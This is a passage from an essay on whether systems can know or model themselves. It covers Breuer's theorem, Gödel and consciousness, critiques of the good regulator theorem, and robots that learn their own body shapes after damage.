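A program can therefore have its own complete text, but it can't necessarily work out everything it will do. Suppose some procedure could correctly predict, for any program, whether that program will print "yes". By Kleene's theorem, one could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text, prints "no" if the procedure predicts it will print "yes", and prints "yes" otherwise. The prediction would be wrong, so no such procedure exists.

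### A fixed design and a changing state

The text of a quine stays the same while the program runs and does not record the changing contents of the computer's memory. Similarly, an animal's DNA contains instructions for building the animal but no information about whether the animal is running or asleep. Systemic self-knowledge has to include information about the system's current state, because the system's parts need to respond to what it is doing now.

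A system of ten units, each of which is on or off, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. A part consisting of four of those units has only $2^4 = 16$. If the part's state is to indicate the state of the whole, each state of the part must stand for exactly 64 states of the whole, because the other six units can be in any of $2^6 = 64$ states whatever the four are doing.

A cleverer code would not help, since the part would still have only 16 states. Reading the other units one at a time would not help either, because the part would have to store six readings in four units, and a unit could change as soon as the part had read it. The shortfall grows with the size of the system. Half of a system with 100 such units would leave about a quadrillion possibilities open for the other half.

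All this assumes that the units can vary independently. Suppose instead that the four units fully determine the other six. For example, unit 5 might always match unit 1, and unit 6 might be on exactly when units 2 and 3 differ. The whole system then has only 16 possible states, and the state of the four units identifies which one it is in. But then the other six units can never respond to anything unless at least one of the four changes too. Royce's perfect map would have to satisfy the same condition, since no acorn could fall in England without the map changing at the same instant.

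Most real systems are somewhere in between. If you know the position of one of a walking person's legs, you can work out roughly but not exactly where the other is. If connections among the ten units ruled out all but 64 of the 1,024 states, each state of the part would correspond to an average of only four states of the whole.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops deterministically or partly by chance. Mayburov, in *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, sets out the central condition. Let $R(s)$ be the observer's state when the whole system is in state $s$. If $R(s) = R(s')$ for two states of the whole, the observer cannot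 tell them apart.

In the classical case, this is because anything the observer records must make a difference to its own state. If the observer's state is the same in two states of the whole system, its record is the same too. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), at least one such pair of states exists in every nontrivial case. The exception is again a system in which the observer's state determines everything else, because then any two different states of the whole put the observer in different states.

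Breuer's theorem covers some cases that the counting argument does not. An infinite system may have no more states than one of its parts, in Dedekind's sense, so we cannot show by counting that the part must lose information. But a single pair of states that look the same from the part is enough for Breuer's conclusion. The theorem applies only to present states, so an observer may still discover what the system was doing a minute ago, as far as the observer has room to record it. Someone outside the system can sometimes learn more. For example, Mayburov describes a quantity in quantum measurement that an outside observer can measure but an observer taking part in the interaction cannot measure directly.

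*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) draws the more sweeping conclusion that self-models can only be heuristic, meaning useful but incomplete, and that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory". It argues that the machinery a system uses to interpret signals is more complex than the signals it receives, so the machinery cannot count its own components or work out everything it does. Adding a second level to monitor the first does not solve the problem, because the second level has the same limitation.

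"Heuristic" seems right, but "confabulatory" seems too strong. To confabulate is to make something up while sincerely believing it. They say the same restrictions apply to a system's models of its environment, and a weather forecast is not made up just because it leaves out most of the air. They also accept that a system can have a self-model and use it to influence its own components. Their result and the simpler arguments support the conclusion that a self-model of a changing system must normally be coarse, with each state of the model covering many states of the system.

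### Whether coarseness matters for control

To control something, you only need to distinguish the states that require different actions. Suppose that the ten-unit system works well as long as between three and seven units are on. Of its 1,024 states, 56 have too few units on, 56 have too many, and the other 912 are fine. A part that controls the total therefore only needs to record which of these three groups the current state belongs to, and two units are enough for that. This self-model would have all the information the task requires, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the system.

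But recording a verdict can change the total. In the original code, the controlling part turns on neither of its two units for "too few", one for "fine" and both for "too many". If one of the other eight units is on, recording "too few" leaves the total at one, and the verdict is correct. If the code is reversed, so that two on means "too few" and none on means "too many", every possible verdict is false, because "too few" brings the total to three, "fine" brings it to two, and "too many" leaves it at one. With the original code, a correct verdict is always available.

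So a self-description can go wrong because of its effect on the system, even when it has enough room. Aerts makes a more general argument of this kind in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*. He requires a perfect observer to be able to reverse its answers, and concludes that it cannot perfectly observe some yes-or-no facts about itself. These facts need not matter for control, and a better code can sometimes remove a particular conflict, as the ten units illustrate.

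Fields and colleagues give a biological example of coarse self-control. The gene networks that regulate a cell respond to very simplified signals about its condition, and they cannot distinguish changes that began outside the cell from changes that began inside it. Cells stay alive anyway, which is good evidence that a system can regulate itself without a detailed self-description, though it doesn't show that more detail would be useless.

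A coarse model causes problems when it combines states that need different treatment. The harvester ants have this problem because foragers can return at the same rate when many are struggling to find food as when fewer are finding it easily. Predicting far ahead can be even harder. In the Game of Life, "five living cells" describes both a glider, which moves steadily, and the R pentomino, which spreads irregularly. A self-model that recorded only the number of living cells would be accurate but almost useless for predicting what comes next. The controller with two units does well because someone chose its three categories to fit its task.

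### Gödel's theorem and consciousness

Some people think that these limits do more than make self-models coarse. Their argument starts from the good regulator theorem, which they take to imply that a brain must contain a model of itself in order to regulate itself. Such a model refers to itself, so they apply Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and conclude that there are truths about the brain that it cannot prove. Experience, which seems to resist explanation, is supposed to be one of them. (Douglas Hofstadter's idea that the self is a "strange loop" also draws on Gödel, but more loosely.)

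Gödel published his theorem in 1931. It concerns formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. It applies to a theory if the theory is consistent, a computer can check whether a proof in it is valid, and the theory can prove enough basic facts about whole numbers. Every such theory $F$ leaves some sentence undecided, meaning that $F$ can neither prove nor disprove it.

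To show this, Gödel assigned numbers to sentences and proofs, which turned statements about what $F$ can prove into statements of arithmetic. By a method much like the one in the self-printing program, he then constructed a sentence $G$ for which $F$ proves

$$G \leftrightarrow \text{``}F\text{ does not prove }G\text{''}.$$

Suppose $F$ proved $G$. $F$ can carry out the calculation that checks this proof, so it would also prove that it proves $G$. $F$ would then prove both $G$ and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. If $F$ is consistent, then, it does not prove $G$, so $G$ is true. To show that $F$ cannot disprove $G$ either, we need an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. We can avoid that assumption by using a more complicated sentence in place of $G$, which J. Barkley Rosser supplied in 1936.

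Self-reference alone does not impose formal limits on self-description. A quine, for example, is a program that outputs its own complete source code. The limits also depend on how much a system can express. A theory of whole numbers that has addition but no multiplication can decide every sentence in its language, and *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) restricts the limits to systems whose powers of expression are "great enough". The two-unit controller falls far short of that, since its self-model contains no sentences or proofs.

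A human brain is a more serious candidate, because people can do arithmetic and reason about proofs. But people also hold contradictory beliefs, and nobody has identified a fixed set of axioms from which they derive everything they think about themselves. Even if a brain met Gödel's conditions, his theorem would describe a different limit from the one in the counting argument. The four-unit part lacks information about the other six units, whereas a formal theory has all its axioms and still cannot settle some sentences. Fields and colleagues compare their own result with Gödel's by reading "received" as "true" and "predicted" as "provable", but this analogy does not make a cell's model of itself a theory of arithmetic.

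The last step, from incompleteness to consciousness, would fail even if every earlier step were correct. Gödel's theorem applies to the standard axioms of arithmetic, but a written list of those axioms is presumably not conscious. Requiring a physical system that carries out the reasoning doesn't fix the argument, because a computer could derive theorems from the axioms and few people would call it conscious for that reason. If a brain is conscious because it has some feature the computer lacks, then an account of consciousness has to explain that feature.

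Experience also doesn't look much like a Gödel sentence. A stronger theory can prove $G$, for example one that adds to $F$ the axiom that $F$ is consistent. Chalmers's colour-blind scientist is adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982), and it is hard to see how any addition to her arithmetic would tell her what red looks like. Someone who sees red also doesn't usually need to prove that she sees it, and she may be more certain of it than of most theorems.

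A more modest claim is that people find their own minds mysterious because their self-models leave so much out. A person can notice that she is angry without noticing any neurons, which might make it hard for her to believe that anger is only the activity of neurons. This is fairly plausible, but it depends only on the self-model being coarse, not on Gödel's theorem. It also wouldn't explain why people have experiences, only why they are puzzled by them.

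## Whether self-regulation requires a model of oneself

The first step of the argument from Gödel relied on the good regulator theorem. If that theorem showed that a brain must model itself to regulate itself, then anything that keeps itself going, including an ant colony, would need some self-knowledge. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the engineer Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out to show that building a model is a necessary part of regulation, not just one good way to do it.

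### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setting, a system is in some state $s$, a regulator gives a response $r$, and the state and response determine an outcome $z = f(r, s)$. When a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, for example, the state covers the movements of the bird and the gun, the response comes from the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. The states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator may respond partly at random, so we describe it by the probability $p(r \mid s)$ of each response in each state.

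Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z).$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and about 1.58 bits if three outcomes are equally likely.

According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. Its response to state $s$ is $r = h(s)$, where $h$ is a mapping from the set of states $S$ to the set of responses $R$. "Simplest" means only that the regulator does not choose at random where a fixed choice would do just as well.

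Most of Conant and Ashby's proof is a lemma about entropy: in any given state, all the responses that an optimal regulator ever uses must lead to the same outcome. They prove the lemma by contradiction.

1. Suppose a regulator achieves the minimum entropy, but in some state $s$ it sometimes gives $r_1$, which leads to $z_1$, and sometimes $r_2$, which leads to a different outcome $z_2$. Let $z_1$ be the outcome that is more common overall. (If they are equally common, either will do.)
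2. Make the regulator give $r_1$ slightly more often in state $s$, and $r_2$ less often. This moves a small probability $\delta$ from $z_2$ to $z_1$ and leaves the other outcomes alone.
3. As $\delta$ grows, the entropy changes at the rate
$$\log_2 \frac{p(z_2)-\delta}{p(z_1)+\delta},$$
which is negative because the top of the fraction is smaller than the bottom. So the entropy falls, although it was supposedly at its minimum already.

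To prove the theorem, we choose for each state one of the responses that the regulator uses there and make it give that response every time. By the lemma, this changes no outcome, so the entropy is still minimal, and the response is now a function of the state.

### A regulator that ignores the system

Suppose the state $s$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the regulator chooses a response $r$ from the same three numbers. The outcome is $(s + r) \bmod 3$, the remainder when $s + r$ is divided by 3, and the goal is an outcome of 0. The best response is then $r = -s \bmod 3$, so the regulator answers 0 with 0, 1 with 2, and 2 with 1.

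If a regulator tosses a coin between responses 2 and 0 when the state is 1, and otherwise responds correctly, the outcome is 0 five times out of six and 1 the rest of the time. The entropy is about 0.65 bits. Following the lemma, we can shift all the probability to the response that leads to the more common outcome, and the entropy falls to zero. Each state now has its own response, so the regulator mirrors the system to the extent that you could work out the system's state from the regulator's response.

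Now give it a fourth response, "reset", which makes the outcome 0 whatever the state is:

| State | Respond 0 | Respond 1 | Respond 2 | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A regulator that always resets is also optimal. It needs no sensor, and nobody could learn anything about the system's state by watching the regulator. Yet it satisfies the theorem, because a rule that assigns the same response to every state is still a mapping from $S$ to $R$. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the same point about constant responses and concludes that interpreting such a regulator as a model isn't sensible.

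The theorem does not cover every optimal regulator. One that tosses a coin each time to decide between resetting and responding with $-s$ also gets 0 every time, but its response is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and describe them as unnecessarily complex. That description is fair, but the word "every" in their title is still wrong because these regulators are optimal too.

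Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. The rule $r = 1 - s \bmod 3$ always produces 1, so its entropy is zero too, although it never achieves the goal. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit. In the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader imagines a regulator that could fight the tendency of a city's streets to fill with garbage, but with mixed results. By doing nothing, it guarantees that they fill up, which makes the outcome more predictable. (Another reader replies that a "good" regulator here is only one that keeps the output regular.)

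### Which system the model would represent

Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its surroundings. In the mathematics, $S$ covers everything in the system except the regulator, and the regulator's response depends on a state that is already settled. If that state included the response, the regulator would have to respond to what it was about to do.

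The theorem can still apply inside an animal. One part of a brain might be the regulator, and the heart or another part of the brain might be the system it regulates. The animal as a whole would then have some information about itself. But each regulator would still be outside the system it regulates, so the theorem would not require any part to model a whole that contains it.

Conant and Ashby also distinguish two kinds of regulation, and they prefer the one that relies less on information about oneself. Their example is a cow keeping its blood at a steady temperature. When the blood cools, a centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. They call this error-controlled regulation, because an error has to occur first. But when ice-cold air is blown past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first, because nerves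 in the skin detect the cold and the cow responds before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call this cause-controlled regulation. They consider it superior because it can in principle prevent every error, and they treat error-controlled regulation as a reserve.

So the better method uses information about the air, and the inferior one uses information about the cow's own blood. An animal that cannot foresee every cause of trouble presumably needs the inferior method as a backup. Still, the theory behind the good regulator theorem gives no reason to think that better self-regulation always means more self-knowledge.

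### Conditions that do require a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) says he thinks the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. He points out that its proof lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state. The rule $r = -s$ is therefore only a thin sort of model, because the regulator receives $s$ and doesn't have to infer anything.

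His first repair gives the regulator only data from which it could work out the state. The simplest optimal regulator's response still depends only on the state, so it behaves as if it had worked out the state and then ignored the rest of the data. But it need not work out the state internally. If the data were photographs of a dial, a list pairing each photograph with a response would work just as well.

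His second repair deals with incomplete data and replaces low entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The response then depends only on how probable each state is, given the data. Wentworth was unsure whether the same holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. Harwood's later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, offers a proof for that case and also lets the outcome depend partly on chance.

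Neither repair forces a regulator to contain a model. For that, Wentworth adds a second round of information and requires four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to store what it needs from the first.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later information can set many different tasks. Whenever two sets of early data imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one possible task has a different best response under each.

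Suppose a woman gets a weather forecast in the morning. In the afternoon, someone will offer her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains the next day, but she does not yet know the price. If she forgets whether the chance of rain was 30% or 40%, she won't know what to do if the price is 35p, because she should refuse at 30% and buy at 40%. The price could be anything, so she has to remember the exact probability, but she can forget whether she heard it on the radio or read it in a newspaper. She keeps information equivalent to the probabilities of the possible states given her data, and Wentworth proves that any regulator that meets his conditions does the same.

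This is a much better reason to call something a model. No animal makes perfect decisions with no wasted memory, although one that came close would presumably have to store something similar. The theorem also concerns only which information the regulator stores, so it does not require a miniature working copy of the system. Wentworth says in the comments that he was more interested in when a model would mirror the system's structure.

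Wentworth's conditions can require a regulator to have some knowledge of itself, but only if its later decisions depend on its own condition and it can't check that condition when it makes them. Suppose a robot checks its battery and gripper in the morning and receives an unknown job in the afternoon. It needs to remember how much charge it had and whether the gripper was damaged if it can't check them again, but it doesn't need to remember the charge if it can read the battery gauge when the job arrives.

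### Watt's governor and the internal model principle

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle of Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham (1976). Under this principle, a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances if it is to remove the error completely and robustly in the long run. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) sets out the assumptions. The system must be linear, which means roughly that the combined effect of two inputs is the sum of their separate effects. Its laws must not change with time, and a finite list of numbers must be enough to describe its state. The disturbances must come from another system of the same kind. Similar results exist for some nonlinear systems, but they need further assumptions, and no equally general version is available.

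Watt's governor is a good test because it looks like a regulator that models nothing. In the late 1780s James Watt adapted it to steam engines, whose speed tended to change with the load. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

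In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target and calculates how far to adjust the valve. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine continuously influence each other without any of these steps. Van Gelder argued that the notion of representation is the wrong tool for describing their relationship. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. Both descriptions fit the same machine, so the disagreement seems to be largely about how much something must do to count as a representation.

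The governor doesn't remove the error completely, so it is not a counterexample to the internal model principle. Suppose the valve is half open at the target speed of 100 revolutions per minute, and opens by another 5 percentage points for each revolution per minute the engine loses. If a heavier load requires the valve to be 60% open, the engine settles at 98. It can't return to 100, because at 100 the valve would be only half open.

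A different controller could keep opening the valve while the speed was below 100 and keep closing it while the speed was above 100. It could come to rest only at exactly 100, with the valve wherever the load required. This controller does contain an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense, because the valve stays where it is when there is no error, just as a steady load keeps the same value until something changes it. On a ship whose propeller rises partly out of the water with each swell, the load would go up and down in a regular wave. The controller would need an oscillator with the same period to cancel the wave's effect on the speed completely.

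Watt's governor isn't optimal in Conant and Ashby's sense either, because the engine's speed still varies with the load. Their theorem doesn't apply to it, then, and Wentworth notes that the theorem is trivial for feedback control in general. The governor worked well enough for many engines without meeting either theorem's conditions.

In the internal model principle, as in Conant and Ashby's corollary, the model represents something outside the controller. But if we count the engine and the governor as one system, the position of the governor's arms carries information about the speed of the whole and controls the valve. This is systemic self-knowledge, as minimal as in the hall with twenty radiators. Any system that regulates itself by feedback has at least this much self-knowledge, because the regulator has to respond to the state it is regulating. A system with a reset response, or one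 that deals with every disturbance in advance, can regulate itself without it.

### Models as shared information

Ruffini wanted a theorem that does not assume linear systems or perfect regulation. He treats the world, $W$, and the regulator, $R$, as computer programs that exchange signals. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string of symbols $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, whereas a million coin tosses usually need a program about as long as the list of results. Regulation succeeds if it makes the world's output simpler, and its success is the gap

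$$\Delta = K(\text{output without } R) - K(\text{output with } R).$$

For Ruffini, the regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information. The amount they share is

$$I(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W, R),$$

which is the number of bits we save by describing the two programs together.

The theorem concerns how probable it is that a particular pair of programs produced the regulated output $x$, if shorter programs are more probable to begin with. For some constant $C$,

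$$P(W, R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{I(W:R)} \cdot 2^{-\Delta}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that this probability is roughly $2^{K(x) - K(W,R)}$. The world program can print the unregulated output on its own, so $K(W)$ is at least the complexity of that output, up to a constant. Writing $K(W,R)$ as $K(W) + K(R) - I(W{:}R)$ then gives the bound. If regulation makes the output 100 bits simpler but the two programs share only 80 bits, the bound is $C$ times about one in a million. Ruffini concludes that a regulator that greatly simplifies the output very likely shares substantial information with the world.

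This conclusion does not seem to follow. A machine might print a million random zeros and ones unless someone holds down a button, which makes it print only zeros. A regulator that only holds down the button, another example of the reset response, would make the output about a million bits simpler while containing almost no information about the machine.

The theorem does give this pair a tiny probability, but that is because a program containing a million random digits is itself improbable, and connecting it to a better-informed regulator would not make it more probable. Ruffini mentions a sharper bound with an extra factor of $2^{-K(R)}$, which he leaves out for simplicity. Two programs cannot share more information than either contains (apart from a constant), so this factor cancels any advantage from sharing information. The sharper bound is never more than roughly $C \cdot 2^{-\Delta}$,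 whether or not the regulator contains a model. Ruffini also recommends looking for success across many tasks, which would be better evidence of a model for much the same reason that Wentworth's theorem needs a variety of tasks.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors.

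At each step, the agent is in a state $x$ and its environment is in a state $y$. The agent's state determines its action. The environment then changes and produces a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. The theorem uses three definitions:

- The good set $G$ contains every pair $(x, y)$ that the observer counts as a success.
- A regulating set $Q$ is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.
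- The belief that the observer attributes to an agent in state $x$ is the set of environment states that the regulating set pairs with $x$:

$$B(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in Q \,\}.$$

Consider a thermostat that has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The sensor reports "low" at 19, "fine" at 20 and "high" at 21. "Low" turns the heater on, "high" turns it off, and "fine" leaves it as it was. The good set includes having the heater on at 21 degrees, but a minute later the room would be at 22, so the regulating set has to leave that pair out. One regulating set is

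$$Q = \{(\text{on}, 19),\ (\text{on}, 20),\ (\text{off}, 21),\ (\text{off}, 20)\}.$$

The pairs form a cycle. When the heater is on, the observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. When the heater is off, the observer can interpret it as believing that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees.

These beliefs also have to change sensibly. Suppose the heater is on and the sensor reports "fine". A minute of heating raises a room at 19 or 20 degrees to 20 or 21, and the report rules out 21, so a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20. But the heater stays on, so the thermostat's belief is still "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details like this, as long as its new belief includes every possibility that the evidence leaves open.

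Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator with regulating set $Q$ if and only if its beliefs change consistently, at least one of its states comes with a belief that something could satisfy, and whatever it believes implies that its goal is met. The proof is short because each condition restates part of the definition of a regulating set. For example, if the pair $(x, y)$ moves to $(x', y')$, staying within $Q$ means exactly that $y'$ is in $B(x')$. The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they say that extending it to random systems is not straightforward.

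The good set can also concern the agent's own state. For example, a lizard might bask on a rock while the sun is out and move to a warm burrow as soon as clouds approach. The good set contains every pair in which the lizard's body is warm, whatever the weather. This includes the pair in which a warm lizard is on the rock under cloud, but that lizard will soon be cold, so the regulating set has to exclude the pair. An observer can therefore interpret the basking lizard as believing that the sun is out. Although the lizard is regulating itself, the model an observer attributes to it under the theorem is a model of its environment.

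This depends largely on the definitions. Beliefs are sets of environment states, so the theorem can't attribute beliefs about the agent to the agent itself, and it doesn't show that self-regulating agents lack self-models. The observer also chooses the boundary between agent and environment. She could treat the lizard's brain as the agent and the rest of its body as part of the environment, and the same theorem would then attribute beliefs about the body to the brain.

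Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. Someone has to choose the boundary, the goal and the regulating set, and another person could choose differently and attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. They don't think the interpretation is arbitrary, because it depends on real patterns in the system's behaviour. But some interpretations are not worth taking seriously. A doorstop has only one state, so any belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the door's surroundings are. Their contrasting example is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Her beliefs change with what she finds out, so attributing a model to her explains a lot.

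If even a doorstop has a model, we learn very little from finding that a regulator has one, and we can't conclude from it that the regulator has systemic self-knowledge.

### Models without experience

Some people use the good regulator theorem to argue that machines could be conscious. They say that anything that regulates its environment well must contain a model of it, and that having such a model is enough for some form of experience. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) reply in *From Maps to Metabolism* that the theorem gives a necessary condition for regulation, not a sufficient condition for consciousness. A thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, but nobody concludes that it is conscious.

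Bishop and Nasuto's objection is right, and if anything it concedes too much, because they accept that regulation requires internal models. Conant and Ashby's proof does not establish this in any interesting sense. Bishop and Nasuto also think consciousness depends on the self-maintaining metabolism of living things, which is much more controversial, but their objection doesn't rely on that view. Someone could also reply that only a special kind of model, such as a model of oneself, gives rise to experience. That claim would need a separate argument, because the theorem does not distinguish such models from a thermostat's.

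### Vehicles that steer without a map

Virgo and colleagues mention Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles as apparent counterexamples to the idea that regulation requires a model. Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, described these imaginary machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two wheels, and each sensor slows the wheel on its own side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the left wheel turns more slowly and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. As it gets closer, both wheels slow down until it stops nearby.

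Someone who saw only the vehicle's behaviour might wrongly suppose that it contained a map with the lamp marked on it. Bishop and Nasuto describe a similar mistake about how an ant walks. Its gait seems to require a sophisticated controller, but the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer argued that much of the gait results from the mechanics of the ant's body and their interaction with the ground.

The vehicle's wheel speeds are a function of the light that reaches its sensors, so it satisfies Conant and Ashby's weak notion of a model. It stores nothing for later, so Wentworth's theorem gives no reason to expect a model in his stronger sense. On Virgo and colleagues' approach, an observer might say that the vehicle believes the lamp is to its left whenever its left wheel is slower. This interpretation is less trivial than the one given for the doorstop, since the belief changes as the vehicle turns. But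 the belief is about the lamp, and nothing in the vehicle represents its wheels or how its sensors connect to them.

The vehicle doesn't need that information while its wiring stays the same. But if someone swaps the two wires, a lamp on the left will slow the right wheel, and the vehicle will turn away from the light. It will keep turning away however often it fails, because it cannot detect that its own body has changed.

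## What self-models add in robots, neural networks and people

An engineer could make the vehicle with swapped wires steer correctly in two ways. She could give it a model of its own wiring and have it correct the model whenever its movements came out wrong. Or she could have it try different ways of steering until one worked, without identifying what had changed. Roboticists have tried both approaches on legged robots that lose part of their bodies.

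### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that could work out how its body was put together. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for each joint's angle, and two sensors for body tilt. Its self-model was a simulation of a body with eight limb segments. The program started with no information about how the segments were connected, so a single chain was one possibility.

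The robot learned its shape in a loop:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program produces 15 candidate self-models that fit the records so far.
3. It tries out possible movements on all the candidates in simulation, and picks the movement whose result they disagree about most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with the new record.
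5. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate candidate and uses it to search for a way of walking, which the robot then tries.

The third step saves a lot of effort. If two candidates both predict that raising a certain leg will tilt the body to the left, raising that leg can't show which is right.

When the researchers removed part of a leg, the loop started again from the best existing model. This time the program kept the arrangement of the limbs and changed only their sizes. It inferred that one leg had become shorter, and the robot found a new gait that kept it moving forward.

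This method found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with seven and eight for two versions that chose their movements at random. The difference between 13 and eight could be luck, but the results after the damage are more convincing. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the method's estimates of its length were off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random versions.

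But all three versions built a self-model. The comparison shows that a robot learns more about its body if it chooses informative movements, but it doesn't show how well a robot would do without a self-model. For walking, the researchers compared the gaits they had found in simulation with random behaviour, which is easy to beat.

The experiment also touches on how a system could tell whether its self-model is accurate. The program could not compare its model with the robot's true shape, but it could check how much its candidate models disagreed. More disagreement tended to go with larger errors (the rank correlation was about 0.43), so the robot had at least a rough indication of how accurate its self-model was.

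### Recovering without a diagnosis

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, took the other approach with a six-legged robot. Its program uses a simulation of the robot's intact body and never updates it. Every so often, the robot tries a gait for three seconds, and the program compares the distance the robot covered with the distance the simulation predicted. A gait that relies on a missing leg does much worse than predicted, so the program learns to avoid gaits like it. It ends up with gaits that don't need the broken part, although it never identifies that part.

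The process took 25 tests and about 20 minutes. With a standard gait, the intact robot covered 78 cm in three seconds, but the damaged robot never covered more than 26 cm. With T-Resilience, the damaged robot typically covered between 30 and 65 cm.

Koos and colleagues also ran their own version of the 2006 method five times for each condition, and it found no working gait for any of the damaged robots. This is weaker evidence against diagnosis than it seems, because the method also did badly on the intact robot, which had no damage to diagnose. Much of the trouble came from gaits that worked in simulation but failed on a real floor.

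Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, made recovery much faster by doing most of the computation before any damage occurred. They used a simulation of an intact six-legged robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits, arranged by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. A damaged robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. If that gait is slow, the program lowers the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones, and the robot tries the next. The search stops when a gait reaches more than 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

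The damaged robots typically took eight trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait. These gaits reached between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, whereas the standard gait reached 0.05 at most on the damaged robots. The fastest new gait matched the speed of an intact robot using the standard gait.

Both of these robots still relied on a self-model, in the form of a simulation of their own bodies, although they did without a diagnosis of the damage. Cully and colleagues also tried searching without the map, directly among the 36 numbers that define a gait, and found nothing that worked. Prior knowledge of the intact body therefore made a very large difference, though partly because the map reduced the 36 numbers to six.

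An outdated self-model can also help expose misleading sensor readings. The six-legged robot estimated its speed with a camera, and an ordinary trial-and-error search sometimes found gaits that made the camera greatly overestimate it. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the measured distance didn't match the one predicted by the self-model, even though that model was wrong about the missing leg.

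When the robot lost a hind leg, about half of the test gaits tipped it over, and T-Resilience did not do significantly better than a simple local search. Koos and colleagues accept that a robot with such severe damage would benefit from an updated self-model.

### Self-modelling robots since then

More recent robots can learn what space their whole body takes up. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) filmed a robot arm with five depth cameras while it moved at random. They then trained a neural network to predict from the arm's joint angles whether the arm would occupy a given point in space. The model was accurate to about 1% of the size of the workspace. The robot could use it to plan how to touch a ball without any part of the arm hitting an obstacle.

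Hu, Lin and Lipson achieved something similar with one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They trained a model of only 333 kilobytes on 10,000 small images of an arm with four joints. The arm used the model to trace a spiral and to move around obstacles whose positions were already known. When the researchers replaced one link with a bent one, the mismatch between the camera images and the model's predictions revealed the change. Retraining on new images brought the predictions back towards the arm's actual shape.

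Hu and colleagues compared their model's predicted images with a randomly chosen training image and with the training image whose joint angles were closest to the right ones. The model had the lowest error in all three tests, which is good evidence that it learned the arm's shape. But they did not measure how well the arm would trace a spiral without the model. Engineers can write equations for an arm like this by hand, so the main benefit is that nobody has to do so again when the arm gets bent.

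Hu and colleagues compare their robot to a person looking in a mirror, but the person has to recognise which of the things she sees is herself. The robot did not have to do this, because their software picked it out of each image by its colour. As with the website software, engineers made sure that the model was of the right machine.

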